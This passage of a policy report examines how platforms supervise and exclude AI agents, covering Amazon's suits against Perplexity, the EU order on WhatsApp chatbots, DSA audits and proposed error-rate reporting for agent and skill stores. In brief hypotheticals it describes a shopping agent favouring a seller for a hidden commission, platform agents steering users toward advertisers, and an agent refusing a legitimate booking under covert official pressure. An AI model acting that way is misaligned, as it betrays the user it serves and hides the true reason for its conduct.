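A company that can check outside agents can also shut out competitors. Amazon and Meta have barred rivals' AI products from services where they offer their own. The European Commission rejected Meta's reasons in an interim order, while American courts have yet to decide how far Amazon can rely on its terms of service to keep rivals out.

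Capture means that supervision, or the rules behind it, serves the companies or officials involved rather than the public. One example is a platform using its rules to favour its own agent. Capture can also happen when companies write the rules they will enforce, or when governments press platforms to do what the state may not do openly.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon inside the user's account. It sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to click. Before Comet's release, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon refused to authorise such products. Perplexity then declined to use a "user-agent string", a line of text that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it.

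Writing for Amazon, Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity in *Demand to Cease and Desist* of covertly intruding into Amazon's store. Amazon also argued publicly that agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food-delivery apps do with restaurants. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because delivery apps used to list restaurants without permission, and California passed a law in 2020 to stop them.

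Perplexity replied that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads, sponsored results" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). It also said that users' login details stayed on their own devices. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025) notes that Amazon was developing similar tools, including Buy For Me, which buys from other companies' shops. In January 2026, independent retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products through Buy For Me without asking them. Amazon answered that they could opt out, although it wanted outside agents to stay away from its own shop unless it had agreed to let them in.

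On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge found that Amazon's refusal mattered even if the user had given permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) interpreted the ruling as extending to agents an older rule about outside services on Facebook. The ruling matched the double-permission standard that Pattison and colleagues saw forming.

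The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the order on 4 August. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who "accesses" a computer without authorisation. The court held that the Assistant is a tool, so the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. Amazon's claim under a similar Californian law failed for the same reason (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

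The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Amazon can still enforce its terms of service against users. The result might also differ for an agent that visits a shop from its provider's servers, like the one buying the kettle.

The appeals court left its decision in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in which it relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the judges about its servers. There is no known ruling on that complaint.

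### Why Amazon also blocked Muse

Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse AI assistant on 20 September (first reported in Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the agent. According to Constantin (2026), *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, collects account data and bypasses the site's personalised shopping pages. Meta had said at Muse's launch that it stores login details securely and that the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) says that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

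Amazon's objections about login details and identification concern security, and it has good reason to raise them. A retailer cannot trace a faulty agent that looks like an ordinary shopper. But an agent that identifies itself to Amazon is also easy to block, so its provider has little reason to disclose it unless disclosure earns some right of access. Amazon's complaint about personalised pages is more about its business than security.

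A site can gain by blocking even a safe agent. Suppose a retailer earns £2 on a kettle and another £1 from advertisements that a human shopper sees. An agent that ignores the advertisements brings in only £2. If the retailer blocks it and 80% of the users return to buy the kettle themselves, the retailer earns an average of £2.40 per intended purchase. If only half return, it earns £1.50. Blocking is therefore more profitable if more than two-thirds return.

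That may help explain why Amazon blocks outside agents while QVC lets them buy. Amazon's shoppers are probably more likely to come back themselves, and the company earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024. Its security concerns may still be valid, but Amazon would have a reason to block Muse even if Meta fixed every one of them.

### WhatsApp and rival chatbots

Meta took the opposite side in a dispute over WhatsApp, which it owns. In October 2025 it changed the terms of WhatsApp's business service to exclude general-purpose chatbots from January 2026. Companies could still use AI to answer their customers, and Meta's assistant stayed in the app. Most of the excluded chatbots mainly answered questions, but such a ban would apply equally to an agent that took its user's instructions through WhatsApp.

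Meta argued that it had built the service for businesses to talk to their customers, and that chatbots strained its systems. Rival providers objected that the change would cut them off from users while Meta AI stayed available. Italy's competition authority acted first, ordering Meta in December 2025 to suspend the new terms while it investigated. Meta then exempted Italian phone numbers from the ban.

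Meta later offered to readmit rivals across the EU for a fee. The European Commission considered the fee too high for competitors to sustain, according to the Associated Press report *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026). On 9 June 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access. Meta had five working days to comply, as The Straits Times reported in *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029. Meta said it would appeal, and complained that some of the world's largest companies would get a service for free that many European businesses pay for.

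The full decision rejected Meta's claims that technical pressures justified the ban and that rivals did not need WhatsApp, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta's offer of paid access also suggests that the strain on its systems was a matter of cost rather than safety, since charging a fee would not make a dangerous chatbot safe.

The Meta case is better evidence of self-favouring than the Amazon case, because a competition authority examined the platform's reasons and rejected them. But the Commission's decision is an interim one to prevent lasting damage to competition, and it has not finally ruled that Meta broke the law.

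### Phone agents in China

ByteDance ran into similar trouble in December 2025, when it released a preview of its Doubao assistant on a phone made by ZTE. The assistant read the screen and simulated taps, so it could work across apps without their developers' cooperation. Within days, some users reported that WeChat had logged them out, and ByteDance disabled the assistant's control of WeChat. Users also reported problems with Alibaba's Taobao and Alipay.

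Tencent, which owns WeChat, said it had taken no special action and that the assistant might have triggered existing security controls. This is plausible, because software that taps the screen for a user can look like software a thief uses to take over an account. ByteDance said its assistant acted only with the user's permission and handed control back for sensitive steps such as payments. But it restricted the assistant's use in financial apps, some games and schemes that reward users for activity.

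Tencent and Alibaba compete with ByteDance in AI, so they could gain from keeping its assistant out. But the public evidence of a deliberate attempt to exclude a rival is much weaker than in the WhatsApp case. No internal documents have become public, and there is no known ruling by a Chinese court or regulator. In later industry pacts, the companies promised to connect different firms' agents, which would make these blocks harder to justify.

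### Should users be able to choose their own agent?

The argument against platform control applies beyond shopping. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of agent by whom they serve. A platform agent stands between the user and a seller, works for the company that controls it and shapes what both sides can do. An agent advocate represents only the user. It could run on her hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, where she could control what it does with her data.

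Platform agents are expected to become the norm because the big platforms already have the users, the data and large AI investments to recover. A user would also find it hard to leave an agent that had learned her habits over several years. Such an agent could steer her towards advertisers' products. It could also monitor whether she follows the platform's rules and stop her before she breaks one, even if the rule is unjustified.

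To avoid this, Kapoor and colleagues call for three things:

- public access to computing power and capable models that platforms do not own;
- open standards for safety and for connecting agents to services;
- market regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors.

If an advocate ran on the user's own computer, no provider could stop a harmful skill. Open safety standards could reduce that problem, though nobody could easily check whether a particular user's agent followed them.

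*Delegation Rights* argues that an agent may simply represent its user, which is a more direct reason to admit outside agents. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, similarly holds that users, not Perplexity, operate the Assistant. This argument is strongest for ordinary tasks in the user's own account. It is weaker for an agent that checks 10,000 prices a minute, because no customer could do that by hand and the retailer pays for the traffic.

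Pattison and colleagues want new rules for the agentic web because existing law leaves so much to each site's discretion. The Ninth Circuit has since made it harder for sites to use hacking law against some agents, but it has done little to limit the terms sites can set under contract law.

Amazon defends its right to refuse by arguing that the owner of a site is best placed to protect it, a version of the cheapest-cost-avoider argument. In its request for a rehearing, the company warned of "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" entering secure systems (summarised in MLex, 2026).

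In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that if sites can create legal barriers through their terms, people may face liability for ordinary visits they did not know a site had forbidden. He acknowledges that Amazon had made its wishes clear and that site operators need some power to fend off attacks, but he expects them to claim more power than they need.

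The cost-avoider argument justifies a platform's blocking an agent that steals passwords or overloads its site, but not its refusing every outside agent, however safe, while offering a similar one itself. A fairer rule would require a large platform to apply the same security tests to its own agent as to outside agents, and to tell an excluded provider what it must fix.

### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

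Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) describes it as the first draft federal law on agentic AI. The draft would require online platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers to provide an interface for outside agents. Users could then choose their own agent, and the platform would have to admit it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

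The draft calls these representatives "custodial user agents". A user must expressly authorise one, limit what it can do and be able to withdraw permission. The idea resembles a 1968 decision that let Americans attach other companies' devices to the telephone network. The idea would address the dispute over identification, because an agent could identify itself to Amazon without giving up its right of access.

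Providers would have to register their agents with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. A registered agent would have to:

- protect the user's data and limit how it uses them;
- keep real-time records of its actions and let the user see them;
- avoid benefiting itself at her expense, causing her foreseeable harm or acting against her instructions or reasonable expectations;
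- get her express permission, which she could withdraw, before delegating to another agent.

These duties would also cover a platform's own agent. If a customer shopped with Amazon's Alexa, Amazon would have to make sure Alexa served her interests rather than Amazon's. The shopping agent that passed over the cheapest kettle to earn a hidden commission would probably breach its duty of loyalty.

The FTC would leave much of the checking to independent certifiers. If a certifier had approved an agent, a court would presume that the agent's provider had complied unless someone proved otherwise. This would reward providers for getting checked but also make it harder for a user to win a case over a hidden commission. A certifier that depended on providers for its fees would have a reason to be lenient.

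Goodman supports the aim but doubts that the technology is ready. An agent's clicks can be recorded, but there is no reliable record of why it chose them. When several agents work together, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to one of them. She does not see these problems as decisive, because Congress could spur the development of better standards and auditing.

Loyalty is also hard to define. A shopper may care about price, quality, status and how a company treats its workers, and she may never tell the agent which matters most. If it buys a more expensive kettle, it may have guessed her preferences wrongly or may be favouring a seller. Goodman warns that the two can be hard to tell apart. A hidden commission would be good evidence of favouritism, but an agent that favours its owner's products might leave no such evidence.

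Goodman's political objection is that the draft relies too much on the FTC's independence, especially in its registration requirement. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire members of independent agencies. A government that controlled the register could favour friendly companies or keep out an agent it disliked.

She also points out that the EU has struggled to enforce similar access rules against Apple and Meta. Any right of access needs an exception for dangerous agents, and a platform could stretch that exception to keep out competitors. The draft covers only commerce, so a platform could still favour itself elsewhere, such as in choosing which messages to promote. Her last concern is that people may lose practice in weighing choices for themselves, which even a perfectly loyal agent would not address.

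### When companies write the rules

Regulators can hardly write good rules for agents without talking to the companies that run them. But those companies may propose rules that require little of them or that cost their smaller competitors more to follow.

The EU's first Code of Practice on Disinformation is fairly strong evidence of the first problem. Platforms and advertisers drew it up in 2018 at the European Commission's request. A review board of media, academic and civil society representatives found that it had no clear and meaningful commitments and no measurable objectives. Some board members represented publishers, which compete with platforms for advertising, but anyone could check the criticism against the text. Signatories agreed to a stronger version in 2022, after the EU had negotiated the Digital Services Act, so the prospect of binding law may have helped.

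Evidence that companies use rules to burden competitors is weaker. Facebook backed the bill that became FOSTA. Craigslist closed its personals section after Congress passed the bill, and Facebook announced its own dating service less than two months later, in May 2018. The timing fits the theory that Facebook accepted a burden that would be harder for its rivals to bear. But no public document shows that this was its motive, and Facebook was also under heavy political pressure at the time.

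In 2021 Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that platforms should keep their Section 230 protection only if they had adequate systems for finding and removing unlawful material. Facebook already had large systems for this. He also suggested the standard could vary with a platform's size, which would have reduced the burden on small companies. Congress did not adopt the proposal.

The same problem could arise with agents. Suppose a certificate costs £20,000. A provider with 11 million users pays less than a fifth of a penny per user, while the two developers with 2,000 users pay £10 per user. Large providers can therefore accept an expensive check that would drive small ones out, even if everyone involved wants safer agents. AI companies and payment firms are already writing the technical standards by which agents identify themselves and pay. That gives them an opportunity to favour themselves,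 but doesn't show they have done so.

### When governments lean on platforms

A government can sometimes get a platform to do what a court would not let the government do itself. In 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop handling payments for Backpage, a classified advertising site that carried sex ads. Both companies did so within days. A federal appeals court held that Dart had probably violated the First Amendment by using threats against the companies to suppress lawful speech along with any illegal ads.

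This is strong evidence, because the court had the letter and could compare its date with that of the companies' response. It is also directly relevant to agents, because card networks can stop an agent from paying at almost every shop at once. An official who wants to disable an agent may therefore need to persuade only two companies.

App stores face similar pressure. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app that let people report sightings of US immigration officers. Attorney General Pam Bondi said that the Justice Department had demanded the removal and that Apple had complied. Apple said law enforcement had told it about safety risks. Bondi's statement is good evidence that the government made the request and that it influenced Apple's decision, but it does not settle whether the app was dangerous or the demand illegal.

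Pressure over COVID-19 posts is harder to assess. Emails showed White House officials repeatedly urging Facebook and other platforms to remove posts or make them less visible. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that officials had pressed Meta for months to censor some material, including humour, though he said the company made the final decisions. The Supreme Court dismissed a challenge that year in *Murthy v. Missouri* because the plaintiffs had not shown standing to sue. The platforms had begun restricting such posts under their own policies before much of the contact, so it was difficult to link a particular removal to a particular official.

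That link could be even harder to prove with an agent. Suppose an official privately asks a provider to stop its agents from booking coaches to a demonstration. A user asks for a seat, and the agent replies that it cannot help. She has no deleted post to point to, and she cannot tell whether the refusal came from the official's request, the provider's own policy or a fault in the model.

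## Can outsiders check how a platform supervises?

Outsiders can often find out how much a platform removed, but rarely how much of that was harmless or how much harmful material the platform missed. European law requires more disclosure than most, but the resulting reports, database and audits don't reliably provide either figure. Developers of AI agents disclose even less than platforms do.

Suppose a store announces that it removed 5,000 skills this year, up from 1,000 last year. Attackers may have become more active, the store's scanner may have improved, or the store may have begun removing harmless skills. To tell which, an outsider would need to know what share of the removed skills were harmless and what share of the remaining ones are harmful.

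### Germany's complaint counts

Germany's NetzDG required social networks to publish a report every six months if they received more than 100 complaints a year about unlawful content, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. Facebook's first report listed far fewer complaints than YouTube's or Twitter's. On 3 July 2019 the Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million because the figures were incomplete, according to the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2019).

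Facebook counted only complaints made through its hard-to-find NetzDG form, The Hans India reported. The regulator assumed that a "considerable" number had come through the ordinary reporting tool, according to DW's *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints*. The regulator said the omission gave the public a "distorted picture" of how much illegal content there was and how Facebook dealt with it, CFO reported. Facebook replied that its reports complied with the law but that the law was unclear.

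The case shows that a platform can lower its complaint count by moving the form. Comparing several platforms helps expose this because one very low figure stands out. But even complete figures would not have shown whether Facebook decided the complaints correctly.

### The EU's database of decisions

The DSA goes further by requiring platforms to report individual decisions. They must send each statement of reasons to a public database run by the European Commission. The largest platforms began doing so in September 2023. In the first 100 days, the eight largest social media platforms submitted 353 million statements, or about 41 a second.

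In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) analysed all of these statements and compared them with the platforms' own reports. They found that a "remarkable fraction" of the data was inconsistent, and that X's data was the most inconsistent. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their reports but recorded no fully automated decisions in the database. X also reported some automation but recorded none in the database.

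Some of these contradictions may come from the form rather than an attempt to mislead. Trujillo and colleagues concluded that the database's structure did not fully suit what platforms needed to report. It also let platforms be vague. For example, they could give "scope of platform service" as the category of a violation, from which a reader learns little more than that the platform did not want the material. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal and colleagues (2024) studied a sample of 131 million statements from a wider group of platforms, including shops and app stores. They concluded that the database gave some insight but that its reliance on self-reported data limited its value.

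Even accurate entries wouldn't reveal either kind of error. The database doesn't contain the removed post, so nobody can use it to check whether the removal was right. It also leaves out every harmful post the platform never acted on.

The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong. But each platform measures its own accuracy, and one that relies on successful appeals to count errors will miss every mistake that nobody contested.

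### Auditors chosen by the platform

The largest platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined the first audit reports, which covered 19 platforms and search engines. An auditor can check how a platform produces its figures, much as a bank's auditor checks how the bank monitors suspicious payments without reviewing each one. Financial auditors have standards developed over decades, but *Beyond Self-Reporting* describes platforms using different formats and metrics, which makes their figures hard to verify or compare. Since July 2025 the EU has required platforms to collect the figures for their transparency reports in a common format, which should make comparison easier.

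Tech Policy Press reported that every company except Wikipedia received a negative overall audit opinion, because failing any mandatory provision was enough to receive one. But *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) found that most opinions on the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks were positive. Auditors mainly checked whether a platform had documented a process and linked each risk to a countermeasure, which is weak evidence that the countermeasure worked.

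The campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects that the law calls these audits independent although the platforms choose and pay the auditors. X, for example, replaced its first auditor, FTI Consulting, with another firm, BDO, after FTI gave negative opinions on the risk duties. FTI was the only auditor to give such opinions. Among other failings, X had claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not produce it. Before switching auditors, X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's own investigation.

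BDO followed industry guidance against giving an opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. Other firms had done the same for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round. The firms argue that the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. But this leaves readers without an opinion where they most need one. The Commission later fined AliExpress, for example, over its checks on illegal products. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists "illegitimate audit gaps" among five structural problems.

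Albert thinks X's choice of BDO was conspicuous, because X could expect BDO to withhold its opinion. Changing auditors is not suspicious in itself, and some EU rules on financial audits require it. But a platform that can replace a critical auditor has strong influence over the next one, even if nobody discusses it. Platforms also have few auditors to choose from, since Deloitte, EY and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits.

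### Researchers' access and the case against X

Researchers have no client to please, but they depend on platforms for data. Twitter (now X) ended free access to its API in early 2023, and many research projects stopped. The EU's Digital Services Act gives eligible researchers a right to study public data on the largest platforms.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision finding a breach of the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists an unreliable advertising database and a misleading "blue checkmark" among the breaches. The third breach was obstructing researchers, as X's terms had banned even eligible ones from collecting public posts automatically (scraping). The fine was lower than expected, according to *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (Bloomberg, 2025).

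In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to give researchers free access, process their applications faster and stop banning them from scraping. The national regulators' joint board had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit the changes. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that X has six months to make the changes and must then submit an external audit. The Commission opened its investigation in December 2023, so researchers may have to wait more than three years from then for working access.

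X is also still challenging the fine in court despite the agreed plan, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). In September the US Justice Department applied to support X's case. Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the Commission said it was ready to defend its decision. A company backed by a powerful government may feel less pressure to open its records.

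The Commission settled a case against Meta on 30 November 2026 by accepting binding commitments, which Meta must carry out within four months. The commitments concern user reports and complaints but should also improve the figures. According to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and Meta will separate reports of illegal content from reports of broken platform rules. A low count of illegal-content reports will then be less likely to result only from people failing to find the form. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, calls the improvements superficial because problems such as unjustified account suspensions remain.

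Access to public data mainly helps researchers find what a platform missed. To study wrongful removals, they need posts that are no longer public. Since October 2025, a separate EU procedure has let approved researchers ask a national regulator to obtain internal data for them. In principle, they could request a random sample of removed posts this way.

### What is public about agents

These EU duties are beginning to apply to companies that run agents. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The stricter duties start four months after designation, so OpenAI is only now becoming subject to yearly audits and researchers' requests. It is unclear how closely auditors of a search engine will examine what ChatGPT's agent buys or books.

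Elsewhere, disclosure is mostly voluntary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It covers eight kinds of safety information for each agent, and 135 of the resulting 240 entries had no public information. Among the 17 chat and browser agents, which are closer to consumer agents than the other 13, all business products, 66 of 136 entries (49%) had none.

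| What the developer had made public | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 at most |
| Safety testing by an outside organisation | 3 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not only on its underlying model | 4 |
| A programme for reporting security flaws | 18 |

The lack of reports on agents themselves matters because a safe model can become dangerous once it is given a payment card and a faulty skill. Staufer and colleagues also found known incidents or security concerns for eight of the 30 agents. Security researchers had identified some of these, including several flaws in Perplexity's Comet browser. An agent with no known incidents may therefore be safe, or it may have attracted less attention.

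Disclosure varied widely. Claude Code had public information in all eight categories, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had it in only one. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. That fits British regulators' complaint that some companies had been slow to talk to them.

The figures are almost a year old, and some developers may have published more since. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had found the same imbalance a year earlier, with ample information on what agents could do and little on safety. The newer edition used different rules for choosing agents, so comparing the two doesn't show whether disclosure has improved.

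Neither edition measures how often agents cause harm in use. AI companies' figures for banned accounts don't either, because they count accounts rather than actions.

Skill stores are easier to check because anyone can download the skills they list. Security firms could therefore count malicious skills on ClawHub without its help. But outsiders can't normally download skills that a store has refused or removed, so they can study the bad skills it missed much more easily than the ones it wrongly blocked.

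### A minimum report

An agent platform could give outsiders a reasonable picture with five items, published every six months:

| Item | What to count | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agents listed and refused | Submissions, refusals and later removals, with reasons | Whether each decision was right |
| Harmful actions per million tasks | Confirmed harms of each type, divided by all tasks | Harms that nobody noticed |
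| Time to detection | Days from the harmful action to its discovery: the median and the slowest tenth | Harms not yet discovered |
| Appeals upheld | Removals, appeals and successful appeals | Developers who did not appeal |
| Independent random sample | Mistakes among both removed and retained agents | Very rare harms, unless the sample is large |

A store would count skills the same way as agents. The store sees little of what skills do after installation, so the agent provider would have to supply the figures on harmful actions and detection.

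Some of these figures are misleading on their own. Suppose a provider's agents complete 10 million tasks and its monitor finds 40 harmful actions, or 4 per million. If a better monitor finds 120 in the same tasks, the published rate triples even though the agents are no more dangerous. Median time to detection is misleading in a similar way, because a provider that also uncovers old, well-hidden mistakes can look slower than one that catches only obvious ones.

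Reviewers can estimate both over-removal and under-enforcement only from the random sample. Appeals come from developers who object, and user reports concern harms that somebody noticed. In a random sample, mistakes that nobody noticed or contested appear about as often as they do in the whole store. Reviewers need one sample of removed skills to estimate over-removal and another of retained skills to estimate under-enforcement.

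Imagine two stores that publish identical figures for removals and appeals:

| | Store A | Store B |
|---|---|---|
| Skills removed | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Skills retained | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Appeals upheld | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
| Harmless skills in a sample of 1,000 removed | 300 | 60 |
| Harmful skills in a sample of 2,000 retained | 20 | 120 |
| Estimated wrongful removals | 1,500 | 300 |
| Estimated harmful skills left up | 500 | 3,000 |
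| Estimated share of harmful skills caught | 88% | 61% |

Store A removes too many skills, while Store B misses many more harmful skills. Outsiders can't see this difference in the stores' first three figures. Which store does more damage depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

The estimates are imprecise. Allowing for sampling error alone, Store A could have left up anywhere from about 300 to 770 harmful skills. Rare harms are even harder to measure. If one skill in 627 were malicious, as among the public skills Liu and colleagues examined, a sample of 2,000 would contain only about three malicious skills.

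Reviewers can learn more from the same effort by sampling risky skills more heavily. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 retained skills can make payments. Reviewers might examine 1,500 of those and 500 of the other 45,000. Each sampled payment skill would then represent about three skills in the store, and each of the others would represent 90. An agent provider would similarly need to sample risky tasks more heavily, because at 12 harmful actions per million, a simple random sample of 10,000 tasks would probably contain none.

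Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly judged 1% of harmless skills to be harmful, they would report about 20 harmful skills in a sample of 2,000 from a store that had none, which is as many as they found in Store A. A second reviewer should therefore judge every skill the first one flags, without seeing the first verdict, and the report should state how often the two reviewers disagreed.

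A regulator, or an auditor that the platform cannot dismiss, should draw the sample without warning. Meta's staff repeatedly cleaned up the searches that Japanese officials used to judge its ads, and a store could do the same if it knew which skills reviewers would examine. The store would also have to keep a copy of everything it refused or removed.

Checking 3,000 skills at two hours each would take 6,000 hours, which is more than a year's work for three people. A large store can afford to pay for that, while a small one could provide the four counts and let a regulator sample its skills occasionally.

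### Privacy, secrets and wrongdoers

A sample of skills raises few privacy problems, because a skill's package normally contains no user data. A sample of agents' actions is much more intrusive, because reviewers have to read parts of users' logs. They could read these on the provider's premises, with names removed, and see only the steps around a payment or message. The published report needs only totals, but a platform should merge very small categories so that readers can't identify the people in them.

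Companies have a fair claim to keep their detection methods and developers' code secret, but a much weaker claim to withhold their error rates. A competitor learns little of use from knowing that a store wrongly removed 1,500 skills. The total number of tasks could reveal how fast a provider is growing, so a company that objects could publish the error rate and give the total only to the regulator. Reviewers would have to keep any developers' code they see confidential, as auditors already do with business records.

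Attackers would benefit most from knowing the exact rules, such as how many reports it takes to hide a skill on ClawHub. They could also use detailed error rates, for example if they learned that a store misses 40% of malicious payment skills but only 5% of other malicious skills. The store could give that breakdown to the regulator at once and publish it after improving the scanner. It has much less reason to withhold its overall error rate, because attackers can already test a scanner by submitting skills and seeing which ones pass.

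## Which safeguards have made delegated enforcement work better?

The best-measured safeguard is making companies pay for harm they could have prevented. Scam losses in Britain fell by about a fifth after banks were required to refund victims, although some of the fraud may have moved elsewhere. Cheap outside appeals improved decisions in a laboratory experiment, but the EU's version omits two important features of the tested design. Identity checks on traders are common, but hardly anyone has measured their effect. How well outside inspectors work depends heavily on who chooses and pays them.

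### British banks and scam refunds

In an authorised push payment scam, a fraudster persuades someone to send money from their own bank account. Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims, normally within five business days and up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. They may deduct up to £100, and they can refuse customers who took too little care, unless a vulnerability made it hard for those customers to protect themselves.

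The duty replaced a voluntary code that many large banks had signed. In 2023 the signatories refunded 68% of their customers' losses, while most other firms refunded 17%. The code helped the signatories' customers a lot, but other firms didn't have to follow it. Chinese companies' pledges on agents have the same weakness.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the value of authorised push payment (APP) scams was about 21% lower in the first year of the reimbursement duty than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Victims got back 65% of the money they lost, up from 54%. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which introduced the duty, commissioned the evaluation.

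The duty took effect for every bank at the same time, so Frontier had no control group. Its best evidence is that fraud fell most at the firms with the most to lose. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. Chance may explain part of the difference, because unusually bad results tend to improve anyway. But banks told Frontier that the duty had led them to introduce or speed up measures such as payment holds and closer monitoring of incoming money.

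These measures and claims handling cost between £44 million and £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. This calculation excludes the extra refunds because they only move losses from victims to banks.

Some fraudsters may have switched to payments that the duty doesn't cover. Losses from scam payments abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the duty caused all of that increase, its net result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain, even after counting likely savings on scams that victims have yet to report. Frontier still thinks the duty was worth its cost, since fraud would probably have grown without it.

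The PSR (2026) reports a higher refund rate, 88% over the first 18 months. Its figure covers only payments within the duty's scope, whereas Frontier's also includes many payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and transfers between a customer's own accounts. A victim whose case falls outside the scope may not receive a refund.

Despite a common objection to refunds, there is no sign so far that people who expect their money back become careless. Firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had taken too little care. But in a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the duty to refund, so most people had no reason to change their behaviour.

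Frontier also evaluated the PSR's policy of publishing the fraud and refund records of the largest banking groups, which began in October 2023. Banks compared themselves with their competitors, but Frontier found little evidence that publication made them prevent more fraud, and no clear evidence that customers left the worst performers. Published error rates for agent stores would therefore probably be more useful to regulators than to people choosing a store.

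### Making platforms share the bill

Some people Frontier consulted objected that the duty falls on banks even though many scams begin on online platforms. A bank can hold a suspicious payment but cannot remove the advertisement that led to it. The PSR plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use.

The EU's new Payment Services Regulation goes further: under the deal that European Parliament and Council negotiators reached in November 2025, banks must refund customers tricked by fraudsters posing as their bank. A bank can then recover the money from an online platform that knew about the fraudulent material and failed to remove it. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) reports that a parliamentary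 committee approved the rules on 1 December and that the final vote is due on 14 December. Banks would have 15 business days to pay.

This works like notice and takedown, except that a platform that ignores a warning may also have to cover the bank's refund. It gives platforms no new reason to look for unreported scams and does not penalize them for removing honest advertisements after false reports. Its effects are still unknown, but Meta's internal estimate of how much broader liability for scam losses could cost the company suggests that large platforms would take the risk seriously.

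EU law is stricter about payments the customer never authorised. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) summarises the case of a Polish woman who was selling something online. A supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website, then used the login details she entered to take about €700. Her bank refused to refund her because it thought she had been grossly negligent.

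The court ruled on 15 October that a bank in this position must normally refund the customer by the end of the next business day. The only exception is when the bank reasonably suspects that the customer herself committed fraud, which it must report to the authorities. The bank can try to recover the money from her later, but it has to prove that she was grossly negligent. The customer therefore doesn't have to sue or go without her money while the bank investigates.

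### An experiment with appeals

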